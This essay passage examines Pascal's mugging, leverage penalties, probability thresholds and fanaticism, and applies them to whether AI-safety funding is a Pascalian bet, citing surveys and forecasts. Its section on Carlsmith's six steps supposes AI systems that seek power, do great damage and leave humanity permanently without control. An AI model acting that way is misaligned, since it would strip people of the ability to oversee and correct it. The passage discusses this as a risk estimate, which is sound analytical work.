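In *Pascal's Muggle*, a May 2013 follow-up to the half-rational post, Yudkowsky tries to justify disbelief of that kind, building on a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. If X people exist, only a handful can be in a position to decide the fate of all X, so the chance that a given person is one of them is roughly one in X. The leverage penalty therefore divides a claim's prior probability by the number of people one person could affect if the claim were true, so the prior shrinks in proportion when the mugger adds an arrow.

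The title "Pascal's Muggle" refers to people without magic in the Harry Potter books, and to a danger in the penalty. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros. The penalty sets the prior at about one in a googolplex, and overturning it takes about 10<sup>100</sup> bits of evidence, more than any human can take in. A misfire in the observer's neurons would always be a more likely explanation. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky with blue fire and the neighbours scream, but his victim calmly declines to pay. A few days later the same man rejects a colleague's equations for dark energy, although they are simple and fit all the data. He rejects them because they imply that our descendants could number a googolplex, which would give people alive now too much influence.

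About three weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had criticized reference classes for this same fault, giving a verdict that no evidence can change. Whether the penalty has this fault depends on the numbers. He supposes that the part of the universe we can reach might one day support 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life. About 10<sup>11</sup> people have lived so far, each for a century or less. The prior chance of being among the few on whom all the rest depend is then about 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ 10<sup>80</sup>, or 10<sup>−69</sup>. He raises this to 10<sup>−68</sup> by allowing up to ten decisions to help settle anyone's fate. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 2<sup>226</sup> is about 10<sup>68</sup>, so 226 bits are enough to make the claim an even bet, while the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second.

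A bit of data is not automatically a bit of evidence. Looking around a room on Earth counts as evidence because, if things are as they seem, hardly any of the other 10<sup>80</sup> centuries would contain that experience. Being one of perhaps 10,000 people, out of 10<sup>11</sup>, who contribute to a project that saves the future is less probable by a further factor of only 10<sup>7</sup>, or about 23 bits. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who finds such a role too grand to believe in should have far more trouble believing that they live on Earth.

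But the last 23 bits of evidence are harder to get than Yudkowsky suggests. He says the experience of clicking on a charity's donation page can supply them. That experience shows that someone is a donor, but supporters of useless projects click on donation pages too. So the leverage penalty does little to settle the question about heroes and crackpots.

Under the penalty, the expected value of the mugger's offer depends on the evidence and not on how many lives he promises to save. Suppose he promises to save X lives, the prior is one in X, and he then does something a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying. The probability rises to about 10<sup>9</sup> in X, so the offer is worth about a billion expected lives, whatever X is. Without any evidence, however, the offer is still worth one expected life for five dollars, which is a very good price, and infinitely many hypotheses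 worth one life each again add up to infinity. Yudkowsky therefore keeps the complexity penalty as well. With one hypothesis of each length, as before, the expected lives become ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1.

He called this his best current idea and said the problem was still open. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that solutions of this type reverse the proper order, since people should settle what they believe before deciding what to do, rather than pick beliefs that make the decisions come out well. The objection partly applies to Yudkowsky, because one of his stated reasons for the penalty is that the sums must converge. Hanson's counting argument, which does not depend on that requirement, is the better reason.

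### Thresholds, and how to slip under them

*Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* and its comments give rough figures for when a probability is too small to act on. Yudkowsky thinks a 0.01% chance of something big is no cause for panic, and he is usually content to drop a one-time probability of 0.1% from his calculations. He considers 10% much too high to drop from a major strategic decision, though he would be uncomfortable building his life around it. If an asteroid had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity and everyone was ignoring it, he would continue his own work and loudly warn people about the asteroid on the side. If it threatened only one country, he would make sure he wasn't there.

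If these figures are treated as strict rules, a large risk can be ignored by dividing it into small enough parts. Suppose a 1% risk of catastrophe consists of a hundred separate ways it could happen, each with a probability of 0.01%. Someone who ignores every risk of that size ignores the whole 1%. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a 2025 survey of possible cut-offs, credits this objection to the blogger Scott Alexander. Risks can also be divided by time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* points out that a 1-in-100 risk per century is a 1-in-5.2-billion risk per minute. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any rule of this kind inevitably depends on how one divides the possibilities.

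Yudkowsky partly answers this by saying that if the asteroid's odds were very well defined, he would be tempted to collect many risks like it and work on stopping them together. Adding up similar risks before applying the threshold stops the trick, but someone has to decide which risks are similar.

His practical argument for ignoring 0.01% chances also depends on how many there are. He expects to meet dozens. If there are fifty and they are independent, the chance that at least one is real is about 0.5%, and ignoring them all looks reasonable. If there are 5,000, the chance is 39%. The writer Kaj Sotala has proposed a rule that accounts for the number of chances, under which one ignores a kind of event if one expects it to happen less than once in a lifetime. This works for small bets but is far too lax for fatal accidents, since a person can die only once and would like the expected number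 to be well below one.

### A hundred dollars for one chance in a billion

Yudkowsky later added a clarification for prospective donors. If spending $1 billion on a project reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point, then a $100 donation reduces it on average by a ten-millionth of a point, or one chance in a billion. He denies that this is Pascal's wager, because each small contribution to any large effort that either succeeds or fails produces only a tiny increase in its chance of success. It would be a wager if the entire route to success had a tiny chance of working and people used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion. One reader asked in the comments whether this was a bad reason to give MIRI $100, and gave the money after getting an answer.

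Voters are in the same position. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the familiar calculation, which multiplies the benefit of a better government by the chance of casting the deciding vote. The result is only cents if one counts the benefit to the voter alone, but thousands of dollars if one counts the benefit to the whole population. If people should dismiss every one-in-a-million chance as a Pascal's mugging, this reason for voting disappears.

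The distinction is harder to justify in principle. Giving $100 to the billion-dollar project improves the chance of success by the same amount as spending $100 on a scheme that costs only that much in total and has a one-in-a-billion chance of achieving the same thing. Considering donors as a group doesn't separate the two cases. Ten million people who give to the large project raise the chance of success by one percentage point, and ten million people who each fund a different, independent long shot raise it by almost as much.

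The remaining difference is in the quality of the estimates. People can argue usefully about whether a large programme has a 1% chance of success by looking at its plans and at how similar programmes have done. Hardly anyone could tell whether an eccentric $100 scheme has one chance in a billion or one in a trillion, even though the second would make it worth a thousand times less. This uncertainty counts against most world-saving schemes, but it would be a poor reason to reject a long shot whose odds are known, such as a lottery.

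The clarification also has to fit an earlier remark in the post, that one cannot justifiably trade tiny improvements in existential risk against efforts that do nothing to bring about a happy intergalactic civilisation. This probably means that other good works never outweigh even a tiny reduction in the risk. Yudkowsky immediately adds that nobody needs to keep track of tiny reductions while medium-sized ones are available. On this reading, he accepts the ranking that a believer in expected value would give, but relies on having better opportunities so that he doesn't have to act on it. The remark could also mean that nobody may treat a tiny reduction as outweighing ordinary good works. The $100 donor could then choose between two projects that reduce existential risk, the only comparison the clarification discusses, but would have no argument for preferring either to malaria nets.

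### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any view about such chances has an unattractive consequence. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket that offered 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with a probability below one in 10<sup>21</sup>.

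The general argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose that a big enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability.
2. Then there is a chain of swaps, each an improvement, that leads from a certain prize to one with as small a probability as you like.
3. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So the last ticket is better than the first.
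4. It follows that for any certain good, however large, some tiny chance of a vast prize is better.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" (others say "fanatical") if it accepts the conclusion, "timid" if it rejects the first step, and "non-transitive" if it rejects the third.

Yudkowsky refuses the last ticket. If he did so by using a strict probability threshold of 0.01%, he would accept 9,205 swaps and reject the next, even though it offers ten times the prize for almost the same chance. He would also have given up a guaranteed year for a ticket with about one chance in 10,000 of winning. A threshold would therefore still allow equally alarming bets just above it.

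Other forms of timidity, such as putting a ceiling on how valuable outcomes can be, have problems too. With a ceiling, the value of helping people in extreme poverty could depend on how well things went long ago in distant galaxies, because those events affect how close the universe already is to the ceiling. A raffle illustrates a problem for timid theories in general. Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It seems much better if a win instead saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. Suppose 999 more changes follow, each multiplying the larger prize by ten and reducing the smaller one by one life. The ticket then has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives and otherwise saves nobody. Some timid theories have to deny that this is better than the original ticket, even though every change seemed to improve it.

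Recklessness has problems too. Suppose a gamble gives a ½ chance of 2 units of value, a ¼ chance of 4, an ⅛ chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than any prize it can give, and whoever wins a prize should want to swap it for a fresh gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a version of this problem unless it violates another very plausible principle. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, as in Pascal's wager.

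### For and against discounting

Small-probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero, goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends it on much the same practical grounds as Yudkowsky's post, arguing that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

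The simple rule fails when every outcome is improbable. Ten happy years could unfold in countless ways, each very unlikely, and nobody should ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest tail discounting instead, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. But 10<sup>80</sup> lives with a probability just below the threshold still count for less than one life with a probability just above it. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that discounters need a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to keep, and that one kind of procedure leads back to the fanatical verdicts.

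Yoaav Isaacs made a more direct attack in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), arguing that, given a basic dominance principle, ignoring small probabilities permits arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little gain. To see how small risks build up, suppose a button pays one cent and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing whoever presses it. A person who ignores any probability below 0.01% should press it. Surviving 20,000 presses would earn them $200, but they would have a 63% chance of dying along the way. Someone who ignores small probabilities can reply that we should judge the whole series of presses together, which is sensible but requires knowing at the first press how many more there will be.

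Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the long shots because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that people who reject them must turn down attractive trade-offs, and that their rankings can depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some of these arguments damage only the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics face the remaining difficulties too. This reply seems fair, but it doesn't solve the difficulties that both sides share.

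Christian Tarsney, whose *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) examines the arguments on both sides, has also proposed a middle course. Nobody knows how much value the universe will contain regardless of what they do. Given that uncertainty, he argues, a long shot with a higher expected value than a safer option may give no better chance of reaching some levels of total value, and people may then reasonably decline it. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* reports his suggestion that in practice this might happen at around one chance in a billion, which is about the chance the $100 donor faces. His argument permits people to ignore such chances but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't apply to those who care about the difference they make themselves rather than the total.

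Discounting tiny probabilities need not lead people to neglect extinction. Petra Kosonen argues in *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that the risk itself is too large to ignore and that people acting together have a non-negligible chance of reducing it. She conservatively estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. That is a tenth of the 0.01% that Yudkowsky would not panic over, so people who agree about discounting can still disagree about what it excludes.

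### How much of the post survives

Under a reckless theory, Yudkowsky's refusal to act on tiny probabilities is only practical advice, and it no longer applies when no likelier project exists. His warning about invented odds also matters less to a reckless person. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of a payoff worth a million times its cost, but someone persuades the reckless person that the chance is only 0.005%. The expected return is still fifty times the cost, so the reckless person goes ahead.

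The same understatement would lead a discounter who ignores probabilities below 0.01% to treat a 10% chance as zero. This is the half-corrected reasoner the post describes. Yudkowsky's warning matters most for discounters, who need to be especially careful about how they estimate small probabilities.

A ceiling on value also supports Yudkowsky's refusal, since the mugger's extra arrows add almost no value once the ceiling is close. But a ceiling low enough to do this also weakens his reason for ranking a vast future so far above other goods. Someone who gives up transitivity can accept each of the devil's swaps as an improvement and still prefer the first ticket to the last. This fits Yudkowsky's reactions rather well but provides no rule for when to stop swapping. The leverage penalty supports the refusal by changing beliefs instead of decisions, and at the scale of the visible universe,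 evidence can still overcome the penalty, as Yudkowsky requires in the post.

Yudkowsky's specific figures have the least support. None of these positions justifies 0.1% as the cutoff below which a chance can be ignored. A sensible cutoff depends on how many such chances there are, how reliable the estimates are, and what resources it would take to investigate one. Fermi needed few extra resources because he already had the equipment.

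## How the argument bears on AI risk

Yudkowsky wrote the 2013 post while asking people to fund work on AI safety, and critics have long called that request a Pascal's wager. The label covers two charges. One is that AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The other is that the people asking for money would keep asking however unlikely it was, because they think the stakes make up for any odds. Only the second charge accuses them of Pascalian reasoning. The first is an ordinary disagreement, and whoever turns out to be wrong has made a mistake about AI like Szilard's mistake about indium.

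### The dispute over charity

When Holden Karnofsky was running GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence that they work, many people told him that charities trying to prevent human extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value. He answered them in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), using restaurant reviews as an example. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars has a better score than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, but most people would sensibly pick the second. A beer-rating site adjusts for scores based on few reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at its overall average of 3.66. The same formula would give the first restaurant (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or 3.97, and the second 4.70.

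Karnofsky treated charities in a similar way. Suppose we expect from experience that an action's value will usually be near 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Someone then claims that an action has a value of X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Weighting experience and the claim by their reliability gives an adjusted value of X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

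This version of the model also discounts good evidence almost entirely. If the claim of 1,000 had an error of only 10%, the formula would still cut it to about 0.1, because a bell curve assigns almost no probability to values that far from the average. Yudkowsky's Muggle, who sees the sky torn open and still declines to pay, makes the same mistake. Karnofsky noted that the calculation can use logarithms instead, and it then works much better. If actions typically differ by a factor of ten, a thousandfold claim that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand shrinks to about twofold, while one that is accurate to within about 25% stays above 900. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on LessWrong, also warned that the method may count the prior twice, which would happen if the original estimate had already accounted for it.

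A year later, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) assessed MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. One section discusses an argument he had often heard from supporters, "But if there's even a chance". He called it a form of Pascal's mugging, and added that the institute's most prominent people, including Yudkowsky, also thought it invalid. His other objections were factual. He thought the institute's scenario required more separate things to be true than it appeared to, and that there was over a 90% chance that its distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless. That leaves a chance of up to 10% that the distinction matters. Ten percent was Fermi's estimate for a chain reaction, and it is far too high to call Pascalian.

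Yudkowsky agreed that existential-risk charities should not argue from low probabilities. One of his reasons was that people who say the probability can be as small as you like have stopped responding to evidence. When a critic cited a recorded talk as proof that the institute argued this way, Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk if it relied on a chance no better than 1 in 2,000. The talk's estimates were an 80% chance that AI would eventually arrive, an 80% chance that it would kill us without safeguards, a 40% chance that we would manage the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work would be the reason. The product is about 7.7%, which Yudkowsky compared to the odds people accept when they start internet companies.

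The critic reasonably answered that for a donor to use that figure, the last 30% must be the chance that we survive if this particular group gets the money and die if it doesn't. Few donors could be that confident. So the institute had not relied on a tiny probability in the talk, but its larger one may have depended on setting the last estimate too high.

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) narrowed the disagreement further in an email conversation (Luke Muehlhauser then ran MIRI). Karnofsky had read the half-rational post and thought Yudkowsky's approach to evidence was closer to his own than to that of Yudkowsky's fans. But he compared the case for MIRI to a get-rich-quick scheme, which an outsider can reasonably turn down without finding the flaw. He would probably tell a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa, but wanted to spend next week helping it, to spend the week on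 dentistry. Yudkowsky thought fairly simple arguments about AI, taken at face value, made it a plausible top priority, and that people could keep taking them at face value while examining the deeper objections.

The post's warning about invented numbers doesn't really apply to Karnofsky, because he declined to give a number. He was not confident enough to put the chance of a vast future in space as low as 10<sup>−10</sup>, and he did not accept that a higher figure obliged him to act on it. Yudkowsky replied by describing a mistake he had made in 2009, when he doubted that economists understood the economy well enough for their rescue plans to do any good. By 2014 he believed that if the American government had shared his doubt and dropped its plans, there would have been another Great Depression. Karnofsky answered that if someone who knew as little as Yudkowsky did in 2009 had been offered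 control of the Federal Reserve, they should have handed it back to its chairman.

Karnofsky has the stronger argument in this exchange, though his advice is for beginners and stops applying as they learn. He said at the time that he might well end up promoting MIRI or something equally weird. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, which interviewed him, he now works at the AI company Anthropic, preparing for highly advanced AI.

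### Multiplying by the size of the future

Bostrom was more willing to multiply small probabilities by large stakes. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he supposes that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then be worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives. His figure for a civilisation of digital minds spread across space is 10<sup>52</sup> lives. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives that figure a 0.01% chance of being right, supposes that someone reduces the risk of extinction by 10<sup>−20</sup>, and still calculates 10<sup>28</sup> extra expected lives.

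These arguments would hold at almost any probability, so it is fair to call them Pascalian. Philosophers and bloggers were not the only people who made them. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, which defends AI-risk work against the journalist Dylan Matthews, accepts that people at a 2015 conference told him the work was enormously important however small its chance of success.

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential catastrophe below 25%. The tiny number in his later argument is the share of the risk that one effort removes. Making a small contribution to a large project is not Pascalian in itself. But the same arithmetic gives no reason to stop the effort even if the total risk turns out to be one in a billion.

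In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes a related move, in which someone defends a poorly supported claim by giving it a probability of, say, 1% and arguing that the stakes are high enough for it to matter anyway. His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now, will soon fall to a tiny fraction of its present level, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Arguments that appeal to a vast future need something like this hypothesis, because a high risk now makes such a future less likely unless the risk later falls. A species with a 10% risk of extinction every century lasts only about ten centuries on average.

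Thorstad doubts that this combination of claims deserves a probability of 1%, and says it isn't obvious that it deserves even 10<sup>−15</sup>. Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticises, replied in the comments that his 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works. He also complained that Thorstad had called the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive" in his published paper, as though this were enough to dismiss it. Chappell is right that an inconclusive case can still leave a substantial probability, but Thorstad is right that someone has to argue for that probability. Yudkowsky's rule against making numbers up applies to both the 1% and the 10<sup>−15</sup>.

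Counting only people alive today avoids the dispute. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, use the same lower bound as Kosonen, a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-chosen spending prevents an AI catastrophe. With about 8 billion people alive, that spending would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000. On these figures, AI safety is a respectable cause but not the best one, though it would overtake malaria nets if the chance of preventing a catastrophe were more than about two and a half times the lower bound.

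Yudkowsky cannot fully accept this defence. He has said that reducing existential risk beats all other philanthropy because of the value of future galaxies, not because of the people alive now. Thorstad's objection could undermine that ranking even if it leaves ordinary reasons to work on AI safety intact.

### What people put the probability at

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, makes the simplest reply to the charge of Pascalian reasoning. Its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but the stakes made up for it. These answers show that the people surveyed don't think they are making a Pascalian argument. They are poor evidence about the risk itself because, as the author points out, people who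 find the danger convincing are the ones who take jobs trying to prevent it. The author's own guess is about 1%.

Surveys of wider groups give lower figures, but not tiny ones:

| Group and year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023, different question | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
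| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The first two rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. Only about 15% of those invited took part. Opinions varied widely, and the mean answer to the first question was about 16%, well above the median. The second question describes a special case of the first, so its probability cannot be higher, yet its median answer was twice as large. Answers to an earlier survey were also inconsistent. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, while others who were asked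 about every occupation gave an even chance within 121 years.

The last two rows come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on short-term questions. In a later project, the institute had people who were worried about AI discuss their disagreement at length with people who were sceptical. After the discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

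Even 0.12% is twelve times the 1 in 10,000 Yudkowsky calls hopeless, though it is close to the 0.1% he is usually content to ignore. People wear cycle helmets to guard against much smaller risks. Someone who accepts any of these medians can think the danger worth reducing without relying on 10<sup>52</sup> future lives. But all these surveys are at least two years old, and the answers depend too much on the wording for anyone to establish the probability from them.

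The writer and activist Cory Doctorow still calls the argument for AI precautions a Pascal's wager. His *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026) describes a panel where Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, kept insisting that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow disagreed, and asks of this wager, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says people have spent over $1.4 trillion on AI without producing the godlike machine, and could always spend more.

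But companies spent that money on building AI, whereas Bengio wants precautions against it. Doctorow also describes Bengio as very certain that AI is about to become superhuman, and someone that certain is hardly betting on a tiny probability. Doctorow's real disagreement is with that certainty, since he does not think current methods will lead to intelligence at all. His question is still a good one for people who worry about AI, because they should be able to say what evidence would make them worry less.

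### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI step by step. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. It concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do. Each figure below is the probability that a step happens by 2070, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

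| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

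The product is about 5%. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the report and put the total at over 77%. He thought several of the later steps were close to certain once the earlier ones had happened, and that splitting the outcome into stages had lowered Carlsmith's estimate. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages in 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thinks people who make such lists tend to avoid probabilities near 100%, leave out alternative routes, and forget how much they would have learned by the time they reached the later stages.

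The last of these errors can be very large. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the first stage, the candidate's overall chance of surviving any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of surviving the second is 82%. The true chance of surviving all six is ½ × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + ½ × 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or about 27%.

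Carlsmith can answer that he stated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened, which is the proper way to avoid this error. He may not have imagined those situations fully enough, but readers can check this at each step, which they cannot do with a single overall guess. The list also shows where people disagree. Doubling both of the 40% figures raises the total to about 21%, so much of the dispute is about whether AI will be hard to make safe and whether people could contain it if it misbehaved.

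Splitting a forecast into stages can exaggerate danger as easily as understate it. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argues that there are many ways to fail and that survival requires several things to go right. If four things must go right and each has a 60% chance, humanity has only a 13% chance of surviving. Someone who distrusts Carlsmith's multiplication should distrust this one too. A sensible check is to calculate the chances of catastrophe and survival separately, each in stages, and see whether they add up to 100%.

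Carlsmith's six steps average about 61%, and they would have to average about 22% to bring his total below 1 in 10,000. Thorstad, one of the reviewers, estimated the total at 0.00002%, or one in five million, which requires an average of about 8% per step. Yudkowsky would presumably call this an invented sceptical number, while Thorstad thinks very low probabilities are the natural starting point for bold claims about the future. The post gives no way to decide between them except to examine the steps.

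### Probabilities with no sound basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past events resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can check how accurate it is for events this rare.

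When an unlikely disaster doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence about how small its probability was. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each of them 0.01%. If the first disaster doesn't happen, that favours the second forecaster by only 1.01 to 1. About 300 disasters in a row would have to not happen to favour the second by 20 to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that how people are asked for a probability can greatly change their answers. When it asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the median was about 2% among those who answered in percentages and about 1 in 30 million among those who answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events.

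If nobody can justify a probability of 10%, nobody can justify one in a million either. A critic who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore cannot call the danger Pascalian, because that requires knowing that its probability is tiny. The legal scholar and computer scientist Nick Szabo had made a related point against what he called "Pascal's scams". A discussion thread, *[LINK] Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal’s Scams*, quotes his view that the trouble with such beliefs comes from general uncertainty.

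Yudkowsky's remedy is also harder to apply to AI. He wants people to estimate probabilities from known facts, but the known facts about AI may not support any particular estimate. In 1939 physicists at least knew that they had to count the neutrons from each fission, and they did so within weeks. Researchers can measure how AI systems behave in tests, but they do not agree on which measurement would let them estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

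Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their approach passes the narrower version of Yudkowsky's planet test, since it lets people act without first proving that the danger is likely. But it might not protect a planet in danger if the only measures that would work were expensive, such as stopping the development of the most powerful systems. Governments could hardly decide whether the danger justified the cost without some rough idea of how likely it was.

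### The record of AI forecasts

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored some of the tournament's shorter-term questions and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that AI systems reached an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. One of the four was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

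More recent forecasts of AI progress were also mostly too low. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. These forecasts are a much better sample than one remark by Fermi, because people recorded them before anyone knew the results, and they support Yudkowsky's suspicion that cautious-sounding numbers can be badly wrong.

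But these forecasts were about what AI can do and how fast it will sell. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether capable AI gets out of control and whether people can stop it. In Carlsmith's calculation, faster progress mainly affects the first step, and raising that step's probability from 65% to 100% raises the total only from about 5% to 8%. Faster progress could also change the later steps, because it leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe but provides better tools for doing so. The institute found little relation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction.

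Faster progress should matter more to some sceptics than to others. In the institute's later project, the sceptics who gave 0.12% for this century put the chance of AI causing extinction or other very bad outcomes within 1,000 years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. Sceptics who gave a low figure for this century because they expected slow progress now have a reason to raise it, but those who expected people to keep capable AI under control have learned much less from the errors about its speed.
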